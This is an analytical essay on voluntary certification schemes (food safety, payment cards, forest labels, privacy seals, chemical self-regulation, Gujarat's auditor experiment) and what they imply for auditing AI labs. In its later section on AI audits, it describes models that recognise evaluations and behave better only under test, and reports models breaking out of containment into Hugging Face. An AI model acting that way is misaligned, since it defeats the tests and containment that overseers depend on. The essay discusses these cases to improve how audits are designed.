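Large retailers and food manufacturers set up the Global Food Safety Initiative (GFSI) in May 2000. GFSI sets requirements for certification schemes such as Safe Quality Food, but doesn't certify anyone itself. Retailers that accept GFSI's list of schemes take a certificate from any scheme on it. To get a certificate, a factory has to identify the points where contamination could happen, control them, and let outside auditors inspect the results.

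Seven international retailers agreed on the common list, according to The Produce News' *New Wal-Mart food-safety initiative catches suppliers off guard*. But GFSI "seemed to languish", in the words of Food Engineering's *GFSI Update*, until Walmart made certification a requirement in February 2008. Walmart's American suppliers of own-brand food, produce, meat, fish, poultry and ready-to-eat meals had to complete initial certification between July and December 2008 and full certification by July 2009. By 2010 Walmart required certification in all its markets, according to its 2020 case study for GFSI.

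Walmart had more power over these suppliers than most customers have over theirs, because a factory that makes Walmart's own-brand soup can't sell the same tins to another shop. The common list also kept costs down, because a supplier already certified for one retailer didn't need a different certificate for Walmart.

The best recent figures on uptake cover raw poultry. Lim, Zheng and Ollinger (2026), in *Signaling Food Safety*, found that more than half of American poultry plants, including most large ones, held a certificate from one of three major GFSI schemes in 2023–24. Of the meat samples from very small plants that government inspectors tested, only about a tenth came from certified plants. Small plants may sell mainly to shops and restaurants that don't ask for a certificate. An earlier survey cited in the paper found that producers got certified mainly because customers demanded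 it.

Two years after all of Walmart's own-brand suppliers had adopted the standards, an internal study found a 34% fall in recalls, according to Meat+Poultry. Walmart also commissioned a University of Arkansas study of 174 suppliers, which concluded that certification strengthened their food safety programmes. The Consumer Goods Forum (2012), which manages GFSI, announced that result. Neither study is strong evidence, because recalls can fall when companies detect fewer problems as well as when food is safer, and suppliers who have paid for a certificate may be inclined to praise it.

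Government tests for bacteria are more informative. Lim and colleagues analyzed 13,837 *Salmonella* tests and 7,519 *Campylobacter* tests from 592 plants, adjusting for each plant's size and products. Certified plants generally had less *Salmonella*. Only one scheme was associated with less *Campylobacter*, and only two plants in the sample used it. Hu and Zheng (2026) estimate in *Do food safety certifications improve the safety of our food system?* that certification reduces the chance of a positive test by 1% for *Campylobacter* and 0.4% for *Listeria*.

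Lim and colleagues compared different plants over six months instead of following the same plants before and after certification, so the certified ones may have been cleaner to begin with. The share of young chicken carcasses with *Salmonella* also fell over a longer period, from 16.3% in 2005 to 3.5% in the year to April 2025, but certification may not be the cause. In 2008, the year of Walmart's rule, the government also began publishing how well chicken plants did on its *Salmonella* tests, and a sharp fall followed.

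### Payment cards

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) sets out how a business must protect customers' card details, including through encryption, passwords and regular security tests. Visa and Mastercard impose it through the banks that process card payments for shops. A shop can't accept cards without one of these banks, and the bank can lose money if the shop doesn't comply.

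In December 2006 Visa set compliance deadlines for American merchants: September 2007 for large ones, which handled more than 6 million Visa transactions a year, and December 2007 for medium-sized ones. It then fined banks $25,000 a month for each large merchant that missed the deadline and $5,000 for each medium-sized one. The share of large merchants in compliance rose from 12% in March 2006 to 77% at the end of 2007, according to iTnews' *Visa*. Nearly two-thirds of medium-sized merchants complied.

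Visa's figures may overstate compliance. eWeek's *PCI Compliance Among Retailers Growing* reported that Visa had given 38 of the 364 large merchants and 302 of the 1,011 medium-sized ones more time to comply, and had left them out of its calculations. If these exclusions apply to the year-end figures and none of the excluded merchants complied, about 69% of large merchants and 47% of medium-sized ones were compliant. Those would still be large increases in less than two years.

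Fines probably weren't the main reason. eWeek's *Visa Relaxes Retail Credit Card Security Threats* says that the threat of fines had achieved little before Visa started offering rewards, and that Visa softened the penalties as the deadline approached. The main reward was access to Visa's lowest transaction fees, worth up to $10–20 million a year to the largest merchants, compared with $300,000 a year in fines. If compliance cost a large retailer $3 million a year, paying the fines would have been cheaper, but the lower transaction fees would have more than covered the cost of complying.

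The card networks still use penalties. Mastercard's February 2025 rules allow charges of up to $25,000 for a large merchant's first violation in a calendar year, $50,000 for the second, $100,000 for the third and $200,000 for the fourth. Mastercard can also have a merchant cut off, which could lose an online shop nearly all its sales. With so much profit at stake, the joining threshold is close to zero.

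However, many businesses check their own compliance. Mastercard requires the largest merchants to have a yearly assessment, but one of their own trained employees can do it. The smallest merchants must comply but usually don't have to prove it to Mastercard. PCI DSS is therefore better evidence that a few powerful companies can impose a standard than that they can impose outside certification.

Many businesses also fail to stay compliant between annual assessments. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* looks at interim checks made some months before the yearly assessment, at organisations that had nearly all passed a previous one.

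| Year | Share meeting every requirement at the interim check |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% |
| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2017 | 52.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% |
| 2019 | 27.9% |
| 2020 | 43.4% |
| 2021 | 38.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% |
| 2023 | 14.3% |

The 2023 figure looks worse than it is. On average, organisations failed only 4.5% of the requirements, and many were busy preparing for a new version of the standard. Verizon, which sells advice on PCI DSS, doesn't claim that its sample is representative. Judging by the percentages, the sample included only about 63 organisations that year. But some of the failures were serious. The most common was that organisations couldn't show they had carried out the required scans for security holes.

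### Forests

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1993, certifies forests whose managers meet its environmental and social requirements. It also certifies the companies that handle the wood, so a shop can trace a plank back to a certified forest. In August 1999 Home Depot, the largest home improvement chain, promised to favour certified wood. The promise followed more than a year of protests at its stores and a shareholder resolution that won 11% of the vote, according to Trillium Asset Management, which co-filed the resolution.

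BuildingGreen (1999) estimated that Home Depot sold close to 10% of the world's lumber and expected the retailer's promise to pressure forestry companies everywhere. Lowe's, the second-largest chain, announced a preference for FSC wood a year later.

But a preference for certified wood is much weaker than a refusal to buy anything else. Slides from Forest Trends (1999) describe Home Depot's policy as buying wood certified by "FSC or equivalent" wherever possible. Little certified wood was available at the time, so a strict rule could have left the company short of stock. Home Depot did not announce until 2017 that it would refuse wood without FSC certification from the Amazon and Congo basins, which supplied less than 1% of its wood products, according to AlbanyCEO's *The Home Depot Strengthens Forestry Protection and Improves Chemical Standards* (2017).

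FSC had certified 171.4 million hectares by the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). That is about 4% of the world's 4.14 billion hectares of forest. Its main rival, the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), had certified around 296 million hectares by September 2025, or about 7%. Some forests have both certificates, so adding the two figures would count those forests twice. Textile Exchange's *Forest programs in 2024* puts the combined share at about 9.6% in 2023 and slightly higher in 2024.

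European forest owners founded PEFC in 1999, the year Home Depot made its promise. PEFC endorses national schemes, including the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which the American paper industry started in the 1990s. That scheme accounts for roughly half of the area PEFC certifies. NRDC, an environmental group, considers FSC's rivals less credible, but Home Depot accepts all three labels for most of its wood, according to Sustainability Magazine's *How The Home Depot Became a Leader in Sustainable Forestry*.

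A cheaper rival can hold back a strict label even if every buyer wants certified wood. Suppose a forest owner earns a profit of $100,000 a year from these buyers before paying for certification. An FSC certificate costs $30,000 a year and a rival's costs $10,000. If buyers accept either, the owner nets $70,000 with FSC and $90,000 with the rival, so it chooses the rival. FSC is the better choice only if buyers who insist on it account for more than 20% of the $100,000. In general, this threshold is the difference in certification costs divided by the profit from buyers who want certification.

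In 2024, FSC's rival PEFC was far ahead in Germany, covering 79.3% of the country's woodland to FSC's 10.9%, according to Umweltbundesamt's *Indicator* (2025).

Growth had already slowed before the pandemic. FSC UK reported a combined total of 431.4 million hectares in mid-2017, up only 3.7 million in six months. By 2023 the total had fallen to roughly 400 million, partly because both schemes stopped accepting wood from Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Russia had tens of millions of certified hectares. FSC's area grew by 7.4% in 2025, but PEFC's shrank slightly.

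The schemes have also had trouble expanding beyond wealthy countries with well-organised forestry. North America has 54% of PEFC's certified area, while Africa has 2% and Central and South America 4%, according to PEFC (2026). Only 8% of FSC's area, or 13.5 million hectares, is tropical forest. A farmer who clears rainforest for cattle doesn't need to sell wood to Home Depot, so a rule about wood gives them little reason to stop.

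### How the cases compare

The next table adds the cases from earlier sections. The shares measure different things, so they can show whether adoption was near-universal or limited to a small minority, but they don't support a precise ranking.

| Standard | Who could refuse | How concentrated they were | Share reached | Years taken | Rival labels | Law in the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
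| GFSI schemes | Food retailers | A few large chains | Over half of US poultry plants | About 15 after Walmart's rule | Several, all on one list | Compulsory hygiene rules |
| PCI DSS | Card networks and their banks | Very | 77% of large US merchants, by Visa's count | Under 2 | None for merchants | Limits on cardholders' losses; data-breach laws |
| Forest labels | Wood retailers and builders | Slightly | About 10% of world forest | About 25 after Home Depot's promise | FSC and PEFC compete | Many certified forests belong to the state |
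| ISO 9000 | Manufacturers | Varied by industry | Over half of large firms in a five-country survey required it | 4 | Versions for particular industries | European product rules |
| ISO 14001 | American carmakers | Very | 27% of US supplier plants | Under 4 | General Motors accepted a declaration | Environmental laws |
| SOC 2 | Business customers | Slightly | No good figure | Unclear | ISO/IEC 27001 | Duties to supervise suppliers |
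| Underwriters Laboratories | Fire insurers | Worked together | No good figure | Decades | Other laboratories | City electrical codes |
| Ship classification | Insurers, charterers and ports | Worked together | Over 90% of cargo tonnage | More than a century | Several societies | International safety rules |
| INPO | One main property insurer | Very | Every US nuclear utility | Unclear | None | Federal licences and compulsory insurance |
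| Multi-factor authentication | Cyber insurers | Slightly | No good figure | A few, after 2019 | Each insurer set its own terms | Data-breach laws |
| Cyber Essentials | British government | A single buyer | At most 3.3% of businesses with employees | 12 | Other security standards | Government purchasing rule |

Having only a few gatekeepers helped a standard spread, but it wasn't enough. The British government is a single buyer, but most businesses don't sell to it. The carmakers dominated their suppliers, but many suppliers doubted the carmakers would carry out their threat. PCI DSS spread fastest because there were only a few card networks, almost every shop needed them, and compliance brought an immediate financial reward.

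Having several labels did little harm when buyers treated them as equivalent and one organisation set a minimum standard for all of them, as GFSI does for food safety schemes. The forestry labels FSC and PEFC have no shared minimum, so a forest owner can choose the easier one and still satisfy many buyers.

These results broadly fit the threshold account but can't confirm it. Nobody measured what certification was worth to each firm, and it is easy to conclude that a standard's gatekeepers were strong enough when you already know that it spread.

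### Did markets do this without law?

Laws affected every market in the table, so these cases can't show how a market would behave without them. It is more useful to ask whether the law gave gatekeepers a reason to refuse or only backed a standard they had already established.

In Britain, the law gave food retailers a strong reason to ask for safety certificates, though no law required them. Under the Food Safety Act 1990, a retailer could avoid conviction for selling unsafe food by proving that it had taken all reasonable precautions. Audit records were an obvious form of proof for a supermarket selling own-brand food from hundreds of factories. British retailers published a common standard in 1998, and GFSI later added it to its list.

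SOC 2 reports are popular partly because of similar duties. American regulators expect banks to assess their suppliers before signing a contract and to keep monitoring them. A federal privacy law requires hospitals to have written contracts with suppliers that handle patient records. Both rules give purchasing departments a reason to collect evidence about suppliers, and a SOC 2 report is a convenient form of it, though neither rule requires one.

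Liability law helped the payment card security standard spread. Since the early 1970s, American law has capped a credit card holder's fraud losses at $50. Banks and merchants bear most of the loss, so the card networks had a reason to make merchants more careful. AI contracts instead leave most of the loss with customers, who are rarely powerful enough to impose a standard on a frontier lab.

The government also created much of the demand for INPO membership, because a utility could ignore INPO more easily if it didn't need a federal licence and property insurance.

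Law followed private practice in other cases. Fire insurers wrote electrical codes before cities adopted them, and insurers relied on ship classification long before international rules required it. In 2009, well after Visa's deadlines, Nevada passed a law requiring businesses that accept payment cards to comply with PCI DSS. Private companies can start a standard, and a legislature may later extend it to companies that stayed out.

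A law can also help a voluntary standard by making certification cheaper. Suppose full hygiene controls and an audit cost a poultry plant $200,000 a year, and the plant makes $500,000 a year from customers who might demand a certificate. Its joining threshold is 40%. If the law already requires controls that cost $150,000 a year, certification adds only $50,000 and the threshold falls to 10%. American poultry plants are in this position because federal rules require them all to have a hazard-control plan, which is also central to GFSI certification. If no law requires an AI lab to test its models, its cost of certification would include the full cost of testing.

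Governments also influence certification as forest owners. In 2025, almost 214,000 of England's 310,000 hectares of certified woodland were publicly owned, according to the official statistics in *Area of forestry land under certified sustainable management schemes*. Political decisions can also reduce the certified area, as in 2024, when the German state of Hesse withdrew more than 340,000 hectares of its forest from FSC.

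Fear of future laws probably led some companies to adopt voluntary standards, but its effect is hard to measure because a company that adopts a standard to avoid legislation has little reason to say so. American utilities planned INPO while a presidential commission was investigating Three Mile Island. In May 2007, Minnesota passed a law that made businesses pay banks' costs if they kept forbidden card data and then suffered a breach. Visa had already set its deadlines, so the law can't have caused them, but it may have persuaded some merchants to take them more seriously.

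Ford is the best evidence of what a buyer can do without help from the law. No statute required its suppliers to get ISO 14001 certificates, but its preferred suppliers eventually did. However, Ford controlled only its own supply chain. The card networks' standard covered a whole industry without a law requiring it, although liability law gave the networks a reason to care. There is therefore good evidence that markets can make a certificate unavoidable without a legal mandate, but not that they can do so without liability, supervision or any threat of legislation.

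### Missing failures

The cases in the table aren't a fair sample, because successful standards are better documented. They produce certificates, statistics and companies with money to pay for studies, while a failed standard may leave only a press release. Suppose 100 industries try voluntary certification and 10 succeed. If researchers write about all 10 successes but only five of the failures, the published cases will show a success rate of two-thirds instead of 10%. The table can help explain why some standards did better than others, but it can't be used to estimate the chance that an AI certificate will succeed.

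The effect of certification is also hard to isolate because nobody randomly chose which suppliers had to get certified or which industries had powerful gatekeepers. The Associated Press reported in 2008 that the public was already "more concerned than ever about food safety" when Walmart acted, so its suppliers might have improved their practices anyway.

Visa's deadlines came closest to an experiment. A merchant with 6.1 million Visa transactions a year faced a fine of $25,000 a month, while a similar one with 5.9 million faced $5,000 and had three more months to comply. Comparing merchants just above and below the cutoff could show how much the larger fine and earlier deadline mattered. Visa would have to release its records for each merchant, since the published totals don't separate the two groups.

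## Does a certificate still show anything once everyone needs one?

A certificate can become less informative as it becomes more necessary. When customers refuse to buy from uncertified suppliers, careless suppliers have as much reason to get certified as careful ones, and both will look for the cheapest certificate that customers accept. If suppliers choose and pay their certifiers, a certifier that fails many applicants will lose business to a more lenient one.

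Suppose a certificate is worth $500,000 a year to an AI supplier, and customers accept certificates from either of two certifiers. The strict one charges $200,000 and passes 95% of careful suppliers and 50% of careless ones. The lenient one charges $50,000 and passes every supplier. A careful supplier can expect to gain $275,000 from the strict certifier, and a careless one $50,000. Either would gain $450,000 from the lenient certifier, so both choose it.

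Customers could stop accepting the lenient certificate, but they don't always have a reason to. For a purchasing officer who wants protection from blame, a lenient certificate may be enough.

A certificate can stay informative even when many customers demand it. Years after large customers began demanding certificates, certified American poultry plants generally had less *Salmonella* than uncertified ones. Whether a certificate stays informative depends largely on what the certifier measures and what it loses by being lenient.

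### Privacy seals on untrustworthy websites

TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites could display to reassure visitors. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked about half a million popular websites using data from SiteAdvisor, where he sat on the advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software gave each sign-up form a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed each site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware.

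| Websites | Number | Untrustworthy, by SiteAdvisor's tests |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

A seal is good news about a website only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

For TRUSTe, the first probability was about 0.17% and the second about 0.38%. A visitor who saw the seal should therefore have trusted the site slightly less. The pattern held when Edelman adjusted for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

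TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments and users' complaints. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and required no changes in response. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. TRUSTe earned a fee only if it certified the site.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to change something first. Both sides could be right, because TRUSTe's rules didn't limit how many emails a site could send. A site could correct its privacy policy, earn the seal and still send its users a lot of junk mail. Visitors probably thought the seal covered more than it did.

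BBBOnLine, a rival, also required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of its members failed the tests, a better result than other sites had, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The stricter scheme also stayed small. It had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed to new ones.

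Websites didn't need a TRUSTe seal to do business, so the study shows how a lax certificate can attract the wrong companies even when it is optional. If every site had needed the seal, good and bad sites would all have applied. Visitors would then have learned nothing from the seal unless TRUSTe had started rejecting the bad sites.

### Chemical companies that assessed themselves

The American chemical industry's trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989. Public confidence in the industry had fallen, partly because of an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes with more than 100 management practices. But they set their own pollution targets and assessed their own progress, and the association didn't expel anyone for falling short.

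King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with what they would expect from a facility of that size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

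The second finding is less certain than the first. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That method depends on companies that joined or left during the study, and few did. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, so members could improve more slowly than others and still become cleaner.

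In a later study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried harder to separate the programme's effect from differences between the companies that join and those that don't. They covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, and predicted whether a plant's owner would join from characteristics of the owner's other plants, such as how much of their pollution was subject to strict federal rules. Membership didn't reduce a plant's pollution per employee. In some of their estimates, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7–9% higher than that of similar non-members.

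These studies cover a period when the programme did not require outside checks, so they are better evidence about pledges than about certificates. From 2005 it required members to get outside certification, which allows a better test. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that, on average, the new requirement had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* and found no significant effect on accidents.

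Certification may have had a benefit too small for these studies to detect. But the results suggest that an outside certifier isn't enough to fix a weak standard. If the standard requires a plan to reduce pollution but doesn't specify by how much, an honest certifier has to pass a plant that has a plan and pollutes as much as before.

### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors

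The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit from a private firm, which the factories normally choose and pay. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to the new arrangement for two years and left the rest under the old one.

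| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None that affected the auditor | Unannounced, for 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half and as little as 35,000 for the rest |

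Independent engineers also took measurements at some factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the engineers' readings. Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The new system reduced such false reports by 80%.

Factories under the new system then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest ones made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

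Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from better incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors.

The old fees were also suspiciously low. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. For a fee of 24,000 rupees, some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements they reported. Buyers of AI should also be suspicious of an audit that costs less than the testing it is supposed to include.

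Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business despite the repeat measurements. And many auditors couldn't have afforded to do the work if they had been assigned at random but paid the old fees.

The regulator's power to fine or close factories also mattered, since a truthful report gives a polluter little reason to change if nobody acts on it. For a voluntary AI certificate, customers and insurers would have to apply that pressure by refusing to deal with companies that fail certification.

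### Doubts about SOC 2 reports

Low-cost audits are also a concern in software security, where many customers demand a SOC 2 report before they buy. Kelly (2026) warns company boards in *Boardroom* about "audit mills" that offer cheap, easy SOC reports.

The most serious recent allegations concern Delve, a startup that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 audits and certification to ISO 27001, an information security standard. Anonymous accusers say that Delve fabricated evidence and sent customers to audit firms that approved it without proper checks, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). The accusers' own account, DeepDelver's *Delve*, alleges that the evidence included records of board meetings and tests that never took place. The accusers also claim that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, according to Corporate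 Compliance Insights.

Delve denies the allegations. It says independent auditors are responsible for the reports, and that what its accusers call pre-filled evidence was only standard templates. Auditors do reuse a lot of wording, so similar reports aren't proof of fraud, but identical test results for companies with very different systems would be much harder to explain.

If the allegations are true, hundreds of companies may have relied on reports that didn't reflect their suppliers' real security. IANS Research notes that those companies could face legal trouble, which gives customers a reason to check who carried out an audit and how.

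AI certificates could face the same problem. Bramwell reports that AIUC and the accountants' body behind SOC 2 describe their new AI certification as the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. If suppliers can shop around for the cheapest auditor, a broader review won't necessarily be more reliable.

### What an honest AI audit can miss

Even if auditors had better incentives, a certificate for a management-system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, wouldn't show how a model behaves. Papakonstantinou and colleagues distinguish between how a company develops its AI and how the AI affects people, and argue that good development practices don't guarantee good results. Responsible Care had this weakness, because its codes covered management practices but set no limits on pollution.

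In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and senior fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, says the breach revealed weakened safeguards and a failure of containment. An auditor could confirm that a lab has a written containment procedure without learning whether the containment would hold.

Brundage and colleagues warned in January 2026 that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because the developer changes the model or the software around it, or because people start using it differently.

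Suppose a supplier releases a new model every two months, and an auditor tests the first one on the day it comes out. If the auditor tests once a year, customers use a tested model for only two months out of 12. Testing every three months, as AIUC-1 requires, raises that to six months. The supplier has a valid certificate all year in both cases.

Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would. Papakonstantinou and colleagues report that this is becoming more common as models become more capable. They cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which no longer considers testing a model's abilities before release a sufficient safeguard on its own.

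For example, suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 5% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 90% of an auditor's tests and always follows the rule in those. In 1,000 tests, the auditor would expect five violations instead of 50. Running 100,000 tests wouldn't help, because the auditor would get a more precise estimate of the 0.5% violation rate in tests, not the 5% rate in ordinary tasks.

Gujarat's auditors had a similar problem because they arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could turn on its pollution controls for the day. The engineers who repeated the measurements came unannounced. An AI auditor could likewise examine records of real use or make tests look like ordinary requests, although a capable model might still detect the tests. Access to the model's inner workings could also help, but auditors don't yet have a reliable way to rule out every hidden behaviour.

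### Should AI developers choose and pay their verifiers?

Weil expects the independent verification organisations (IVOs) that some states plan to license to repeat the failure of the credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities could shop around for a good rating, which put pressure on agencies to be lenient. AI developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers too, so a verifier that wanted repeat business would have a reason to be lenient. A lenient verifier would be even more valuable to developers if verification also protected them in court.

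A government could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers. But Weil points out that it would need enough expertise to check their technical judgements, and governments' lack of expertise is the main reason for using private verifiers.

Underwriters Laboratories seems to be a counterexample, because its label is still widely trusted even though manufacturers now pay it to test their products. Weil replies that people who buy a lamp want it tested rigorously because it could hurt them. An AI model might attack a company that has never dealt with its developer, so the developer's customers have less reason to care how strict the verifier is.

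Weil would require AI developers to buy liability insurance and have the insurers do the checking. An insurer could hire the same experts as a verifier, but it would lose money if they missed a danger. The government would set the minimum cover and ensure that insurers could pay claims, without having to judge which models were safe. Policies would last a year, and a major change, such as training a new frontier model, would trigger a new assessment.

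The Gujarat experiment supports giving auditors and certifiers a financial stake in being right. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy improved their reports, though that evidence didn't come from the random assignment itself. TRUSTe's record also supports this, since TRUSTe could ignore the consequences of its mistakes. Edelman suggested making certifiers legally liable for their worst mistakes.

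But insurers would learn about their mistakes much more slowly than the auditors in Gujarat did. Engineers there typically repeated a measurement about 10 days after the audit, whereas an insurer might wait years for a claim. Developers would also still choose their insurers, and could pick ones that asked few questions, as many companies did when they bought cyber insurance.

Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $100 million a year. But an insurer with $1 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 million a year. That gives it 1% of the financial incentive it would need to account for the whole risk.

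For this reason, Weil would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and have the government monitor extreme risks. Under another of Weil's proposals, every frontier developer would pay part of the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes, so each lab would have a reason to care about its rivals' precautions.

Compulsory insurance might be a good policy, but it would be a legal mandate. It could create demand for a voluntary certificate only if insurers chose to ask for one.

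### Would licences and independence rules be enough?

CSIS replies that the IVO laws were designed to avoid the rating agencies' failure. Verifiers would need a public licence, and their staff couldn't work for the companies they check or own shares in them. Ohio's bill would also remove a company's legal protection if it had misled its verifier. CSIS adds that an insurer relying on a verifier would still have its own money at risk, so verification would add to the insurer's checks instead of replacing them. Fathom, which designed the IVO model, funded the CSIS report.

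The Gujarat results seriously weaken the first part of this reply. Auditors there already needed the regulator's approval, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for filing false reports. A firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row. Yet 29% of ordinary audits falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. Licensing auditors does little to prevent false reports if the regulator rarely checks their work.

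Banning verifiers from owning shares in the labs they assess removes one conflict of interest, but they still want those labs to hire them again. The point about insurers is stronger, because an insurer loses money if a verifier is too lenient and so would have a good reason to choose a strict one. This incentive would help most if the insurer picked the verifier and the lab bought enough insurance for the insurer's opinion to matter.

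Brundage and co-authors, including Weil and people from Fathom and AIUC, propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards, and it could take away an auditor's accreditation.

The Gujarat experiment suggests that this body should repeat some audits without warning, not only review auditors' paperwork. An auditor who cares only about money would be lenient if:

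G > r × d × L

Here G is what the auditor gains from leniency, r is the chance that somebody repeats the audit, d is the chance that the repeat exposes the false result, and L is what the auditor then loses.

Suppose the body repeats 20% of audits, each repeat has a 50% chance of exposing a false pass, and an auditor that loses its accreditation gives up $5 million in future profit. The expected penalty for leniency is then $500,000. An auditor that expects leniency to bring $2 million of repeat business from the lab still profits from being lenient. If auditors are assigned at random, most of that $2 million disappears, and the same penalty might be enough to deter leniency. Repeat audits and random assignment therefore work better together, as Duflo and colleagues argue.

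Exposing a false result would be harder in AI than it was in Gujarat, because two competent auditors might disagree about whether a lab's safeguards are adequate, while two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar readings. The body would need a standard with specific, measurable requirements before it could fairly punish an auditor for a wrong result.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. Auditors would review again after major releases or serious incidents, and software would monitor the parts of a system that change quickly.

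TRUSTe revoked two certificates in ten years, which suggests that certifiers shouldn't decide for themselves when to withdraw a certificate from a paying customer. Automatic expiry would take that decision away from them, though the studies of TRUSTe, Responsible Care and Gujarat didn't test it. Somebody also has to notice when a model has changed. If the auditor relied on the lab to report its own changes, the lab would be assessing itself, as members of Responsible Care did.

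### Other ways to pay the auditor

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between audit jobs and AI companies. Standard contract terms would make it harder for labs to shop for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for that last proposal, although it tested central payment only alongside other changes.

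A voluntary scheme for AI could copy the whole combination. Suppose five labs each pay $1.2 million a year into a fund. The resulting $6 million could pay for one audit of each lab and a surprise repeat audit of one lab, at $1 million each, the minimum cost Brundage and colleagues give for their second level of assurance. The fund would choose the auditors, and the labs would pay the same amount whatever the auditors found.

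Random assignment would be difficult at first, because few firms can audit a frontier lab. If there were only two or three, a lab could often guess which one it would get. It might also reasonably object to an auditor that had just worked for a competitor. Strict confidentiality rules would help. The fund could also let a lab reject one auditor for a stated conflict of interest, without letting it choose the replacement.

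Labs would also have to stay in the fund. Gujarat could close a factory that didn't submit an audit, but an AI lab could leave a voluntary scheme and buy an easier certificate elsewhere. Banks and insurers could prevent this by accepting only the fund's audits. If they accepted any AI certificate, the labs with the most problems to hide would have the strongest reason to leave.

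## How close are AI certification schemes to being unavoidable for leading labs?

Most of the American labs that sell heavily to businesses now hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. This doesn't show that the certificate is unavoidable, because there is no good figure for how much business a lab would lose without one. Whole-company audits, which would give customers much more information, have barely begun.

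### Who holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate?

There is no reliable worldwide count of certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. The usual source is ISO's yearly survey, but the 2024 edition, summarised in GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), covers 16 other management standards and omits this one. ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, had 96,709 certificates, about 7% of the 1,474,118 for ISO 9001. ISO/IEC 42001 had been out for only a year by then, so its total was probably far smaller.

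The leading labs' position is clearer. Bologa's article for CEPA names six large American certificate holders, and AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* adds that IBM's certificate covers its Granite models. The last column of the table shows who had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI when the European Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025.

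| Developer | ISO/IEC 42001 | Known scope | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | Yes | CEPA gives no details | Signed |
| Anthropic (US) | Yes | CEPA gives no details | Signed |
| Google (US) | Yes | Parts of its AI operations | Signed |
| Microsoft (US) | Yes | Parts, including Microsoft 365 Copilot | Signed |
| Amazon (US) | Yes | Parts, starting with four cloud services | Signed |
| IBM (US) | Yes | Granite models | Signed |
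| Meta (US) | Not on CEPA's list | – | Refused |
| xAI (US) | Not on CEPA's list | – | Signed one chapter of three |
| Mistral (France) | Not on CEPA's list | – | Signed |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot (China) | Not on CEPA's list | – | Not among the signatories |

A lab missing from CEPA's list may still hold a certificate, because the list gives only prominent examples. Where a certificate's scope is known, it usually covers less than the whole company. A customer can't tell from a certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot how Microsoft manages a model it is still training.

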